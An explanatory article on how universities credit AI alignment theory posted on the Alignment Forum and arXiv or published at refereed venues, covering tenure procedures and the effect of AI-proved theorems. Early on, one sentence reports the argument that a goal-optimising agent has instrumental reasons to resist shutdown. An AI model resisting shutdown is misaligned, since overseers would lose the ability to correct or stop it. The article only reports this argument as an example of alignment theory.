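# Academic credit for AI alignment theory published on forums, on arXiv and in refereed venues

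## Alignment theory, where it is published, and what academic credit is

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, act in line with human values and intentions. Most of it is experimental, with researchers training models, testing them and looking inside them. A smaller part is theoretical and uses mathematics and argument. Some of that theory is agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what an ideal reasoning and acting agent is. Some belongs to learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what a program can learn from data and how fast. *An Alignment Journal*, which announces a new journal for the field, also counts formal safety proofs and the theory behind interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network) as alignment theory.

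Theorists publish AI alignment theory on web forums, on the preprint server arXiv, and in refereed venues, which are journals and conferences that accept a paper only after selected experts have reviewed it. Universities give different amounts of academic credit for each.

### What alignment theorists write, and who they are

Alignment theory produces definitions, conjectures, theorems and conceptual arguments. One line of work from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, includes examples of the first three. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an outrageous coincidence turns up in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise statement about circuits.

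Let \(C\) be a reversible circuit, meaning a network of logic gates that turns \(3n\) bits into \(3n\) bits and whose input can always be recovered from its output. \(C\) has property \(P\) if no input ending in \(n\) zeros gives an output that also ends in \(n\) zeros. This is a definition, so nobody can prove it wrong, and its value depends on what people can do with it. There are \(2^{2n}\) inputs ending in \(n\) zeros, and a thoroughly scrambled output ends in \(n\) zeros with probability \(2^{-n}\), so a random circuit should have about \(2^n\) inputs that break the property. Having none would be a very unlikely coincidence unless something in the circuit's structure explained it.

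The conjecture is that something always does. More exactly, there is a fast checking algorithm \(V\) that takes the circuit and an "advice string" \(\pi\), which serves as supporting evidence. Whenever \(P\) holds, some reasonably short \(\pi\) makes \(V\) accept. \(V\) must also reject 99% of random circuits, whatever \(\pi\) it is given. It may wrongly accept the other 1%, so it does not have to prove \(P\). A later post, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, proves that under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. This theorem holds even if the conjecture is false.

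Conceptual arguments use few or no formulas. Some fit in a sentence, such as the argument in *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) that an agent optimising for a goal has instrumental reasons to resist shutdown, because shutdown would get in the way of the goal. Others are as long as an essay. In the autumn of 2018, the newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that produced much early agent foundations work, pointed readers to Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem". The essay compares the state of alignment, as Yudkowsky saw it, to a world that wants to build rockets but has no calculus or celestial mechanics.

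The writers work in several kinds of place. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote their introduction to agent foundations at MIRI. Rohin Shah compiled another introductory series while at CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and later moved to the AI laboratory DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who wrote a third, was working at ARC by 2021. Some authors have no institution and publish on the forums in their own time. Only some of these people need a tenure file, which contains the CV, publications and outside experts' letters that a university uses to decide whether to give someone a permanent post.

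### The Alignment Forum and why its founders wanted a forum

LessWrong is a large public discussion site. The Alignment Forum is a members' forum for alignment research that runs on the same software, and every post on it also appears automatically on LessWrong. A LessWrong post reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promotes it. The forum's revised FAQ of 2021, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post without review. Anyone else can submit a post and may wait a few days for a decision. To become a member, a person needs several existing members to be excited about their work, and doing alignment research professionally is not enough.

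Forum posts have no referees. Readers vote on a post to give it a score, called karma, and raise objections in the comments. The site keeps a separate score that counts only Alignment Forum members' votes, so that LessWrong readers can tell the specialists' opinion from that of the general readership. A high score is evidence that members thought well of a post, but much weaker evidence that any of them checked a proof line by line.

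At the launch in October 2018, the founders explained that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. With the internet available, they expected a forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review, and so to help a young field settle its standards and methods. The 2021 FAQ repeats the argument and lists the advantages: immediate publication, links that anyone can share, and "distributed rating of quality", which it equates with "peer review" (the quotation marks are the FAQ's).

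The Alignment Forum was also created for practical reasons. According to the EA Forum, a smaller site called the Agent Foundations Forum had served the same researchers since about 2015. Raymond Arnold's *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, from July 2018, describes that site as difficult to maintain, hard for new researchers to get into, and tied to a single approach. Arnold also argues that "a semi-private forum" would best meet some of alignment researchers' needs. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, gives most weight to newcomers. In Habryka's account, specialists want to talk without explaining everything, beginners need somewhere to prove themselves, and promotion from LessWrong was meant to help both. Habryka hoped that good ideas and their authors would "get noticed and rewarded", but the rewards on offer were karma, promotion and perhaps membership. The announcement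 does not mention university careers. In a survey of 34 people invited to the beta, the content they most wanted to see was new theoretical work of the MIRI or CHAI kind, which scored 4.4 out of 5.

### arXiv and workshops

arXiv is a free online archive of preprints, papers that their authors make public before refereeing or without it. Volunteer moderators with expertise in the subject look at whether a submission is scholarly in form and likely to interest the field. They do not referee it, and they send the author no comments. As *Availability of submissions* explains, new papers normally appear in batches from Sunday to Thursday, though moderation can delay them, by several days if a paper goes "on hold", according to *Submission Status*. Conceptual work has a harder time than theorems, at least where it looks like a position paper: Singh (2025) reports that since 31 October 2025 the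 computer science section has taken such papers only with proof of acceptance at a refereed venue.

A workshop is a meeting of a day or two, often attached to a big conference. The organisers choose the contributions. Many workshops publish no proceedings and let authors publish the same work elsewhere, before or after the meeting. Seldin (2026), in *Call for Contributions*, invited published work, work under review elsewhere and work in progress to a learning-theory workshop in Copenhagen, all on the same terms. Authors get an audience and some comments.

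### COLT, ALT, NeurIPS and the journals

The Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and the conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT) are specialist venues for proofs. ALT's 2027 *Call for Papers* lists AI safety and alignment among its topics. COLT's 2027 *Call for Papers* mentions neither, but an alignment theorem about learning would fit under several of its headings. Both conferences hide authors' names from reviewers and let authors respond to reviews before the decision.

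Reviewers at COLT and ALT may not check all of a paper's mathematics. COLT requires authors to submit every proof, in an appendix if necessary, but its reviewers judge a paper mainly on its main text, which can be at most 12 pages. It tells authors to put enough of the proof in the main text to convince a reviewer that the theorem is true. ALT's *Submission instructions* warn that reviewers may not read past the twelfth page, and list the criteria as clarity, significance and originality. The rules make authors responsible for correctness. COLT's 2026 call states this in its policy on language models, which authors may use for the mathematics as long as they vouch for the result.

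NeurIPS is a very large general machine-learning conference, so alignment theory papers compete there with work from across the field. Under the main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors can label a submission "Theory" if its main contribution is analyses and proofs, and reviewers receive guidance to match. The main text can run to nine pages. Proofs can go into appendices, which don't count toward that limit, but reviewers need not read supplementary material. Area chairs oversee the reviewers, and senior area chairs oversee the area chairs.

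A journal editor sends a paper to referees, who can ask for revisions over several rounds. Review has no fixed deadline, and in mathematics it often takes more than a year. This gives referees time to check a long proof properly, which a conference timetable barely allows. Journals and conferences are less separate than they used to be. NeurIPS (2026), for example, has a journal track where researchers present their papers from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a refereed journal.

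### Archival publication and the rules on submitting twice

The outlets also differ in whether they are archival. Archival publication counts as the permanent version of record, and it bars the author from publishing the same work in another journal or conference. The *Instruction for Authors* of CoRL, a robotics conference, defines archival venues as journals and conferences with formally published proceedings, which excludes non-archival workshops and technical reports on arXiv. The term has little to do with whether a text will survive. Neither arXiv nor the Alignment Forum is archival in this sense, although arXiv keeps its papers permanently and, according to its *Latest news*, has agreements with two outside preservation services, and the forum's administrators hope that it will be "the archive and library of the field".

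The table gives each outlet's waiting time and status. Its last column is about DBLP, the standard bibliography of computer science. NeurIPS suggests that authors import their publication lists from DBLP.

| Outlet | From submission to decision | Archival? | Listed in DBLP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | No wait for members; perhaps a few days for others | No | No |
| arXiv | Usually days | No | Yes, as informal publications (computer science) |
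| Workshop without proceedings | About a month at NeurIPS 2026 | No | No |
| ALT 2027 | 12 October 2026 to 5 January 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| COLT 2026 | 4 February to 4 May | Yes | Yes |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May to 24 September | Yes | Yes |
| Journal | No fixed date | Yes | Yes, for computer science journals |

COLT generally refuses work that a journal or another conference with proceedings has published or accepted, or is reviewing, and authors must wait for COLT's decision before sending a submitted paper to a journal. ALT has the same rule for conferences but excludes journal papers only if they have already been published. NeurIPS forbids authors to send a paper to another archival venue while it is under review. It also treats an overlapping archival submission by the same people as prior work, so both papers can be rejected if each makes the other's contribution look too small. COLT and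 ALT allow an accepted paper to appear in the proceedings as a one-page abstract with a pointer to an openly available full version, which suits people whose discipline gives more credit for journal papers.

None of this stops authors from posting their work first. NeurIPS accepts work that is already on arXiv, a personal website or social media under the author's name, although it warns against aggressive advertising during review. ALT encourages authors to use arXiv. A theorist can therefore post a result on the Alignment Forum in January and on arXiv in March, present it at a workshop in the summer, and still submit it to COLT the following winter, as long as it has not already had an archival publication.

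### Three things that credit consists of

Researchers may still submit a result to a refereed venue after it has been public for a year, because different outlets serve different functions. An expert group reporting to the European Commission in 2019 traced the functions of scholarly publishing back to the founding of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. Registration establishes who did the work and when, certification establishes that the findings are valid, dissemination gets them to readers, and preservation keeps them. The group added that in recent decades universities and funders have also used publications to evaluate researchers. Academic credit, as an author experiences it, comes from registration, certification and evaluation.

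The first part of credit is priority, the recognition that someone had an idea before others did. Priority requires a dated public text and later authors honest enough to cite it. NeurIPS gives "the date-stamp of a public preprint" as a reason for allowing preprints. For its 2026 conference, papers that appeared online after 1 March generally count as contemporaneous, so reviewers should not reject a submission because of them. Anything that influenced the submission counts as prior work whatever its date, and the authors must cite it. An arXiv paper has the same standing under this rule as a published one.

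The second part is certification that the work is correct, which is less solid than it sounds. Roosendaal, Geurts and van der Vet (2002), in *Integration of Information for Research and Education*, follow the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that to accept a scientific statement is to regard it as worth further criticism, with no guarantee that it is true. They distinguish an author system, in which work is accepted before publication, from a reader system, in which work is published first and readers decide afterwards whether to accept it. The Alignment Forum is close to a reader system with restricted entry. Roosendaal and colleagues expected reader systems to need new filters against a flood of weaker work, and karma and promotion are such filters. They also thought that some authors would stay away for fear of open rejection.

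The third part is evidence of standing that a stranger can read from a CV. Most people who vote on an appointment cannot judge a theorem in agent foundations, but they may know how hard it is to get into NeurIPS. The Commission's experts describe how journal titles became a shorthand for quality in this way, and they think universities now rely on it too much. In *The Dual Function of Open Access Scholarly Communication*, Gherab Martín divides the work between arXiv, which can serve research itself, and journals, which can serve the institutions that need to assess it. Some mathematicians have already combined the two in overlay journals such as *Discrete Analysis*, where accepted papers stay on arXiv but gain a referee's approval and a journal's name.

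A forum post can secure priority without certifying that the work is correct or giving its author a CV entry that other academics recognize. ARC published *A computational no-coincidence principle* on the Alignment Forum as well as on its own website, and the later post on the amplification theorem credits ARC with the conjecture. This is priority in the ordinary academic sense, and ARC got it without peer review. The lack of review matters little for a conjecture, which has no proof to check, but the amplification post does contain a proof. Readers may have checked every step, but the forum has no procedure for establishing who did or how carefully. On a CV, each post appears as only a title and a web address. A mathematician who has never heard of the Alignment Forum cannot tell from that entry that members vet what appears there, or whether they thought the post was good.

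## What hiring and tenure committees count

Universities decide whether to hire a researcher and later whether to grant them tenure. In between, a new assistant professor in the United States or Canada usually spends several years on probation. *The Logic of the Tenure Decision* compares this arrangement to a guild, where journeymen serve their time and the masters then decide whether to admit them.

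Research counts most in both hiring and tenure decisions. According to *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, most faculty members assume that a candidate needs a strong publication record, and that excellent teaching and service cannot make up for a weak one. Service includes committee work, refereeing and public outreach.

### How a case moves through a university

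A hiring committee first uses applicants' CVs, research statements, teaching statements and letters of recommendation to decide whom to interview. It rarely has time to read everyone's papers. In 2015 the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, advised committees to judge each applicant on their best one or two publications. The advice drew on interviews with the heads of more than 75 academic and industrial units, and was meant to stop committees from rewarding sheer quantity. *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025) explains that people still count papers because the field has grown so broad, and its output so large, that some peers cannot fully evaluate a candidate's work.

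At this step, an applicant can list a forum post on their CV or describe it in a paragraph of their research statement. They could also name it as one of their two best publications, but it would then take the place of a refereed paper.

Letters give committees more detail. Job applicants normally choose who writes for them, whereas in a tenure case the university commissions letters from outside experts. Amato and colleagues recommend about three letters for hiring and four or five for promotion, because some institutions now ask for so many that the work burdens the whole field. *Promotion Letters* explains that universities want letters because CVs and citation counts are imperfect evidence, especially for someone with a short record, and experts can judge the substance. An older CRA memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* (1999), treats publication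 in a good venue as indirect evidence of a researcher's impact and letters from peers as the main direct evidence.

A forum post can help its author most through reference letters. A letter writer can explain that a definition first appeared in a post, and describe who used it and what they proved with it. The committee can accept that account even if its members have never heard of the Alignment Forum.

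Finding suitable letter writers is difficult. Many of the people who know the forum literature work at AI laboratories and nonprofits, and the CRA memo criticized some universities for prohibiting letters from anyone without an academic affiliation. In 2025 Amato and colleagues were still urging universities to allow "at least some" letters from industry and government laboratories. Universities also often want "arm's length" letters, from people who have not worked closely with the candidate, and these are hard to get in a field as small as alignment theory.

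The department's tenured members then read the file, discuss it and vote. *The Logic of the Tenure Decision* holds that this stage affects the outcome most, and that people who read a candidate's publications influence it only indirectly. Karma on the Alignment Forum comes from readers' votes, so it has no formal place in the procedure, though a colleague who follows the forum could mention it at the meeting. In a hiring case, the department also hears the applicant give a talk, which can be about work that exists only as a post if the applicant can defend it under questioning.

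A tenure case usually goes on to a university committee, and then to a dean or provost. The committee's members may be chemists or historians, few of whom could follow a proof in learning theory, so they rely on the department's report, the letters and the CV. They are unlikely to give a forum post any weight unless a letter writer or the department explains why it matters. Amato and colleagues suggest that when the norms of an interdisciplinary candidate's field differ from the department's, the department should document how it will judge the candidate fairly, for instance in the chair's letter. The same document could explain why a forum post matters.

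### Mathematics, computer science and philosophy

An alignment theorist may apply to departments of mathematics, computer science or philosophy, which can value the same CV differently.

Mathematicians publish few papers, most of them in journals. The American Mathematical Society has written short statements since the 2000s to explain this to people in other fields (*Policy Statements and Guidelines*). Its statement on rates of publication, in *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), uses fellowship winners as evidence. Of the 40 mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships, an award for promising young researchers, in 2005–2006, 70% had averaged two articles a year or fewer over the previous five years. The same was true of half of the 22 who won Guggenheim Fellowships between 2002 and 2006. Of the Guggenheim winners' 274 publications, 75% were in refereed journals.

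In 2021, the society approved a companion statement on citations, also part of AMS's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics*. It advises against using citation metrics in hiring and tenure. Mathematicians broadly agree on which journals are best, and this ranking matters much more to them than impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Experts' opinion of the work itself outweighs citation counts and impact factors. The statement also notes that published papers increasingly cite arXiv, and that mathematical journals have accepted citations of well-known unpublished manuscripts for decades. However, being able to cite a preprint does not mean that a department will count it, let alone a forum post, as a publication.

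In computer science, refereed conferences are the main place to publish. Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, rate them "on par with or preferred to journals". The 1999 CRA memo gave reasons that applied mainly to experimental work. Conferences took about seven months to get a paper into print, against one to two years for a journal, and gave each paper four or five reviews instead of two or three. Theorists valued conferences too, but they had a long tradition of revising and extending conference papers for journals, which, according to the memo, made theorists easier to evaluate by the usual academic standards. An alignment theorist who proves theorems can do the same and build a record that both mathematicians and computer scientists recognise.

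Computer scientists had to argue for this treatment of conference papers. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Justification of CS Unit Criteria* defends counting them by quoting authorities in the field, including the opening of the CRA's 1999 memo. A department that wanted to count forum posts would have less to quote. Amato and colleagues do list "early dissemination" among the high-impact ways of sharing research, alongside books, software and datasets, and a sympathetic department could stretch the phrase to cover a post.

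Philosophers look hard at which journal a paper appeared in. The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026), from the blog of the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, sorts journals into four bands:

- extremely prestigious journals, such as *Mind* and *Noûs*, where a single paper can make a huge difference to an author's chances of a job or tenure;
- good journals below that level, such as *Erkenntnis*, where several papers together are a very good sign;
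- journals that neither help nor harm, unless an author publishes too much in them;
- journals that count against the author, typically ones that will print anything for a fee.

Bright thinks a paper in a leading specialist journal can count as highly as one in *Mind*, and that a first paper in a higher band of journals helps more than another in a band where the author has already published. This is one philosopher's impression of how colleagues behave, and Bright reports it reluctantly because Bright thinks peer review before publication is a bad way of finding good work. But Bright also warns, on the blog The Sooty Empiric, that an author who doesn't try to publish through peer review may look weaker for it. A theorist with a dozen forum posts on decision theory and no journal papers is open to this suspicion, whatever the posts contain.

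### What promotion policies mention

For *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work* (2019), Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues collected 864 documents containing written rules on review, promotion and tenure from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. Some documents applied to a whole university and others to one of 381 departments, schools or similar units, 69 of them in the physical sciences and mathematics. The team searched the documents for particular terms and counted how many institutions used each.

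Alperin and colleagues found that many tenure documents mentioned the public or the community, but mostly in connection with service, the part of academic work that universities value least. Traditional research outputs and citation metrics also featured prominently. The study groups blog posts with podcasts and outreach events, as formats that serve the public more directly than journal articles, books and conference presentations do. It argues that the usual measures of prestige reinforce the traditional formats.

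*Public engagement* reports similar evidence from focus groups with faculty members, who tended to see outreach as a bonus that would not decide a promotion. One of them said, "I know what a publication does to my tenure file", but did not know what public engagement did to it.

An Alignment Forum post on agent foundations is written for other specialists, not as outreach, but it looks like a blog post. A committee member who sees a web address and no journal name may well count it as service, which earns the author little even if the committee is generous. Putting the same text on arXiv removes that risk, but the text is still unrefereed, and the computing guidance is wary of unrefereed papers. Amato and colleagues warn that people can use them, along with dubious journals and conferences, to build a record that only seems impressive. For a preprint with more citations and downloads than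 its refereed version, they advise linking the two and making sure that people know about the refereed one.

*Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of such rules. It covers 532 policies on promotion to full professor, from 190 universities and 58 government agencies in 121 countries. When countries are weighted by their number of researchers, 97% of policies included research outputs and 93% included teaching. Policies used quantitative measures of research more often (92%) than qualitative ones (77%), and 61% included the number of publications.

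A mathematics department may follow its own customs while its university applies a general form, which could explain why this finding seems to contradict the AMS, which wants experts to judge the work without using metrics. The result also varies by place. In richer countries (the study's "Global North"), 89% of universities' own policies included some qualitative criterion, against 34% of national policies. A candidate with unusual work therefore has a better chance where the university writes its own rules, since a narrative or a letter can then count. However, the study covers written policies for promotion to full professor, which comes after tenure in North America, and committees may vote differently from what those policies prescribe.

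### How selective conferences are, and how consistent

Committees that rely on a venue's name assume that the venue is selective and that its decisions track quality. The big machine-learning conferences are selective. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions, or 24.52%. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted 5,355 papers for 2026 and reports a rate of 27.4%, based on all 19,525 valid submissions, including 5,042 that their authors withdrew. The rate was 38.9% among the 13,763 papers that received a decision, so how selective ICLR appears depends on which submissions are counted.

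Acceptance rates are also a poor way to compare venues, because authors choose where to submit. COLT attracts people who already know what a good learning-theory paper looks like, so it could accept a larger share of submissions than NeurIPS and still be harder for a typical author to get into.

The consistency of conference review is more doubtful. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had separate committees review some of the same papers. Khuong and colleagues, citing a 2021 analysis by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, report "little correlation" between the average scores that independent committees gave. They also list biases that remain when a conference hides authors' names. One is "decorative math bias", which presumably means being impressed by mathematics that a paper does not need. This bias may help or hurt a theorist, depending on how many competing papers include unnecessary mathematics.

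Even telling good reviews from bad ones is hard. In a 2022 experiment that Khuong and colleagues describe, researchers made real reviews longer without adding useful information. Other researchers scored either the original or the padded version on a seven-point scale. The originals averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29.

During the discussion period for ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and collusion followed. ICLR restored all scores to what they were before authors replied, and asked new area chairs to work out how the discussions would have ended. The organisers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. That is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it is little evidence that any particular borderline paper got the right decision.

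### One theorem in four forms

Suppose a theorist writes a 25-page proof of a limit on how quickly a learning program can work out what a person wants when the person makes systematic mistakes. The theorist could publish it in four ways, and a chemist on the tenure committee who cannot read the proof would learn something different from each.

| Form | Who judged it beforehand | What the chemist can infer | What the chemist still doesn't know |
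|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum post by a member | Nobody | The author had the result by that date | Whether it is correct, new or important |
| arXiv preprint | Moderators, for scholarly form and interest | The date, and that it looks like a research paper | Whether it is correct, new or important |
| COLT paper | Learning theorists, comparing it with other submissions | Specialists thought it worth a place | Whether anyone checked all 25 pages |
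| Journal article | An editor and referees, with no fixed deadline | Experts had time to check the proof and ask for changes | How good the journal is, unless a colleague explains |

A little probability shows how much an acceptance should change the chemist's mind. Let \(S\) mean that the work is strong, \(W\) that it is weak, and \(A\) that the venue accepted it. By Bayes' rule,

\[
\frac{P(S\mid A)}{P(W\mid A)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(A\mid S)}{P(A\mid W)}.
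\]

The last fraction is what the venue contributes. It compares how often the venue accepts strong work with how often it accepts weak work.

Suppose a quarter of submissions are strong, and a conference accepts 60% of the strong ones and 15% of the weak ones. It then accepts about 26% of all submissions, which is close to the real rates at NeurIPS and ICLR. Because a strong paper is four times as likely to be accepted as a weak one, acceptance raises the chance that a paper is strong from 25% to 57%. Acceptance is therefore evidence of quality, but 43% of accepted papers are still weak. If a second committee with the same acceptance rates for strong and weak papers independently judged the accepted papers, it would reject about 59% of them. A rejected paper still has a 14% chance of being strong.

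A chemist on a hiring or tenure committee learns nothing about the quality of a forum post from the fact that it was published, because nobody reviews members' posts first. The post's karma, its score from readers' votes, would help only if the chemist knew how scores differ between strong and weak posts. Appearing on arXiv is slightly better evidence of quality, since moderators turn away some submissions.

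The COLT paper's value depends on the department. A computer scientist will treat it as a full publication, but a mathematician may ask for the journal version. The AMS statement gives an average of 600 days to publication in mathematics journals, based on a study published in 1992. A candidate who submits a long proof two years before the tenure decision may still be waiting for referees when the letters go out.

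A good letter can make much of this counting unnecessary. If an expert has read all 25 pages and explains why the theorem is important, the chemist has better evidence than any venue's name, and it hardly matters whether the theorem first appeared at COLT or on a forum. The chemist then has to judge the letter writer's reputation.

Laboratories and alignment nonprofits need all this less, because the people hiring can be specialists in the same problems. Amato and colleagues consider researchers in industrial and government laboratories "more than qualified" to assess research for universities, and the same people can assess it for their own employers. At ARC, which publishes its own conjectures on the Alignment Forum, a researcher could read an applicant's post, look for a mistake in the proof and ask about it at an interview. A post can therefore help its author get a job at such a place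 without a refereed version. The lack of one becomes a drawback if the author later wants to move to a university and has to convince people who cannot follow the work.

### What a theorem is worth when AI can prove it

Hiring committees have always counted a theorem on a CV both as a contribution to knowledge and as evidence that the applicant is good at mathematics. In 2026, AI weakened that evidence. In May, a language model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about unit distances. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, followed in September. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems.

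The formula above also explains the difficulty. Let \(A\) now mean that the applicant has a good theorem, \(S\) that the applicant is a strong mathematician and \(W\) that the applicant is a weak one. The last fraction was large when only strong mathematicians could prove good theorems. If a weak mathematician can get the same theorem from an AI system, the fraction moves towards 1, and the committee learns almost nothing about the applicant from the theorem. This holds even if the theorem is true and a computer has checked the proof.

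*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey that three MIT mathematicians ran between 17 September and 8 October. The 268 respondents came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs, and most worked in pure mathematics. When asked whether the chance of staying in academic mathematics had gone up or down over the previous couple of months, 69.9% said it had gone down. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% of respondents to the same survey expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get, while 6.9% expected it to make one easier to get.

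These numbers describe only the people who chose to answer. The organisers reached them through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. Almost everyone replied before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so opinions may have shifted since.

The written comments are more useful on credit. One respondent asked how hiring committees would "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers", and noted that senior professors had proved their ability before AI arrived. Another wrote that "the whole economy of 'theorem credits'" no longer makes sense. A student who avoids AI worried about competing with students who use it and have more publications. Others feared that jobs would go to whoever could produce dozens of papers or pay for the best models. One person was relieved, expecting less pressure to publish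 and more credit for good teaching and exposition.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want hiring committees to rely more on talks, discussion and other sustained contact with the candidate, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive. They expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) predicts that departments will expect a mathematician to have added to human understanding and to communicate very well. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) expects hiring committees to eventually stop valuing work that machines do easily.

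So far these are proposals and predictions. The first American hiring season since the October release is still under way, and *The Dialectical Theorem* concedes that people will learn what committees valued only when they see who was hired. Some survey respondents doubted that anyone would pay mathematicians to explain proofs. One suspected that tenured professors were leading that conversation because they wondered what they would do next.

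If committees change in this direction, alignment theorists could gain, because much of what they post consists of definitions, conjectures and explanations, which a list of theorems leaves out. A candidate who can explain in a talk why one definition of an agent is better than another would show the kind of judgement that Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to reward. But talks and discussions take committees much longer than reading a CV, so committees would probably still use CVs to choose whom to invite, and forum posts would face the same problem at that stage as before.

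AI also makes it riskier to post unfinished work. Some of Brandenberger and colleagues' respondents had become reluctant to share work in progress, because someone else could give the problem to an AI system and publish the answer first. One said it was no longer safe to mention open problems or future directions in a paper. A theorist who posts a conjecture on the Alignment Forum still has a dated claim to it, but credit for the proof, which is what mathematics departments are used to counting, may now go to a reader who quickly proves it with an AI system.

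## Alignment Forum posts and the attempts to referee them or move them to arXiv

An alignment researcher can become well known in the field through Alignment Forum posts alone, but that reputation counts for little at most universities. Since 2021, some forum members have tried to change this by refereeing posts on the forum itself, and others by turning posts into arXiv preprints.

### What a post earns on the forum

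Karma accumulates quickly, so a post's score after its first week can't show whether anyone found the idea useful a year later. *Review AI Alignment posts*, from the winter of 2022–23, called for better reviewing. In the comments, one critic complained that people read a post within days of publication, or within weeks if it is hugely popular, and that many vote before they get past the title. The critic admitted being influenced by having had posts kept off the Alignment Forum. Academic papers gain readers more slowly, as citations build up.

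Some comments examine a post in detail. Rohin Shah, who compiled one of the forum's introductory series, reported in the same discussion writing several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months. Shah usually sends feedback on papers privately, and estimated that making it understandable to public readers with very different backgrounds would take perhaps ten times as much work. Other researchers circulate drafts as Google documents and get their most careful criticism there. The finished post may include thanks to these reviewers, but it rarely shows what they objected to or whether they checked the proof.

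Later posts can also cite an earlier one, and the forum lists those links much as a database lists citing papers. Few people outside the community look there. One reader, who used to summarize evidence for companies and governments, recalled almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar or a publications repository did not index.

The most deliberate form of recognition is the yearly LessWrong Review, in which members nominate posts from an earlier year, hold a preliminary vote, write reviews and then vote again. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote. The EA Forum copied this rule for its own review, and *Decade review update posts need 1 review to advance* explains that it stops posts from "just riding on their original karma". LessWrong members nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system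 to reveal what it knows, was an early leader. According to *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, the organisers had awarded reviewers $4,425 by late January 2023, mostly in prizes of $50 to $100.

A high ranking in the Review is better evidence than early karma, since voters have had at least a year to see what became of the idea. But to use that evidence, a hiring committee would have to know what the Review is, who votes in it and how strong the other posts were. *Against EA community received wisdom* argues that decision-makers cannot become experts in every technical area and that governments rely on peer review wherever they can; hiring committees are in the same position.

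### The journal proposal and the two reviews of 2021

Early in 2021, Adam Shimi proposed a Journal of AI Alignment. Some of the field's main texts were hard to publish at machine-learning conferences, and authors who stayed on arXiv or the forum rarely got deep feedback. The journal's editors would include one person from each large alignment organisation and some independent researchers. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from another part of the field. The journal would publish the reviews with the paper, and reviewers would sign them because Shimi thought anonymity was practically impossible in such a small community.

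Several replies were about prestige. A journal certifies work only if outsiders respect it, and a new one would start with no reputation. One reader had heard safety researchers say that a paper in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence was probably not worth reading. David Manheim, who publishes both on the forums and in refereed journals, feared that a separate journal would isolate alignment research further and do little for academic careers. If someone did start one, Manheim preferred an overlay journal, which referees papers that stay on arXiv.

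Another reply recommended waiting a year and a half to three years, because NeurIPS and similar conferences had begun to accept more safety papers, whose authors would go on to review others. Writers would face pressure to be more conventional, which the reply presented as an acceptable trade for a prestigious venue. A harder objection to answer was that many forum authors were seeking academic prestige for work they had chosen partly because academia neglected it.

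In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (February 2021), Adam Shimi proposed starting with reviews on the forum and asked readers which posts deserved one. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that the forum had to tolerate half-finished ideas, but that authors should be able to ask for a tough review once they were confident in a claim. Wentworth wanted posts that survived review to have higher standing. Another reader worried that public criticism would put some authors off writing at all, and Shimi agreed that reviewers should at least warn authors before publishing a review.

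Shimi, Collman and Perret, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, collected the results. The three reviewers published two reviews, both of conceptual posts.

Shimi wrote the first, *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, about a post by Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo had asked what developers could build with current techniques if they had \(10^{12}\) times as much computing power, and described five possible systems, including one that would learn to play every game in a large online shop. He argued that anyone who thinks such systems would transform society should expect transformative AI by the time that much computing power exists. A well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra had given transformative AI only about a 50% chance of arriving by that point.

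The reviewers accepted the reasoning, but their main criticism was that Kokotajlo neither defended the premise that so much computing power could arrive soon nor summarised the sources that might support it. They noted that without the premise, the post could even persuade readers that transformative AI was further away. They admitted that they had not studied Cotra's forecast in full, but a quick look suggested to them that the increase in computing power would take several hardware breakthroughs, although Kokotajlo wanted an argument that needed no new inventions.

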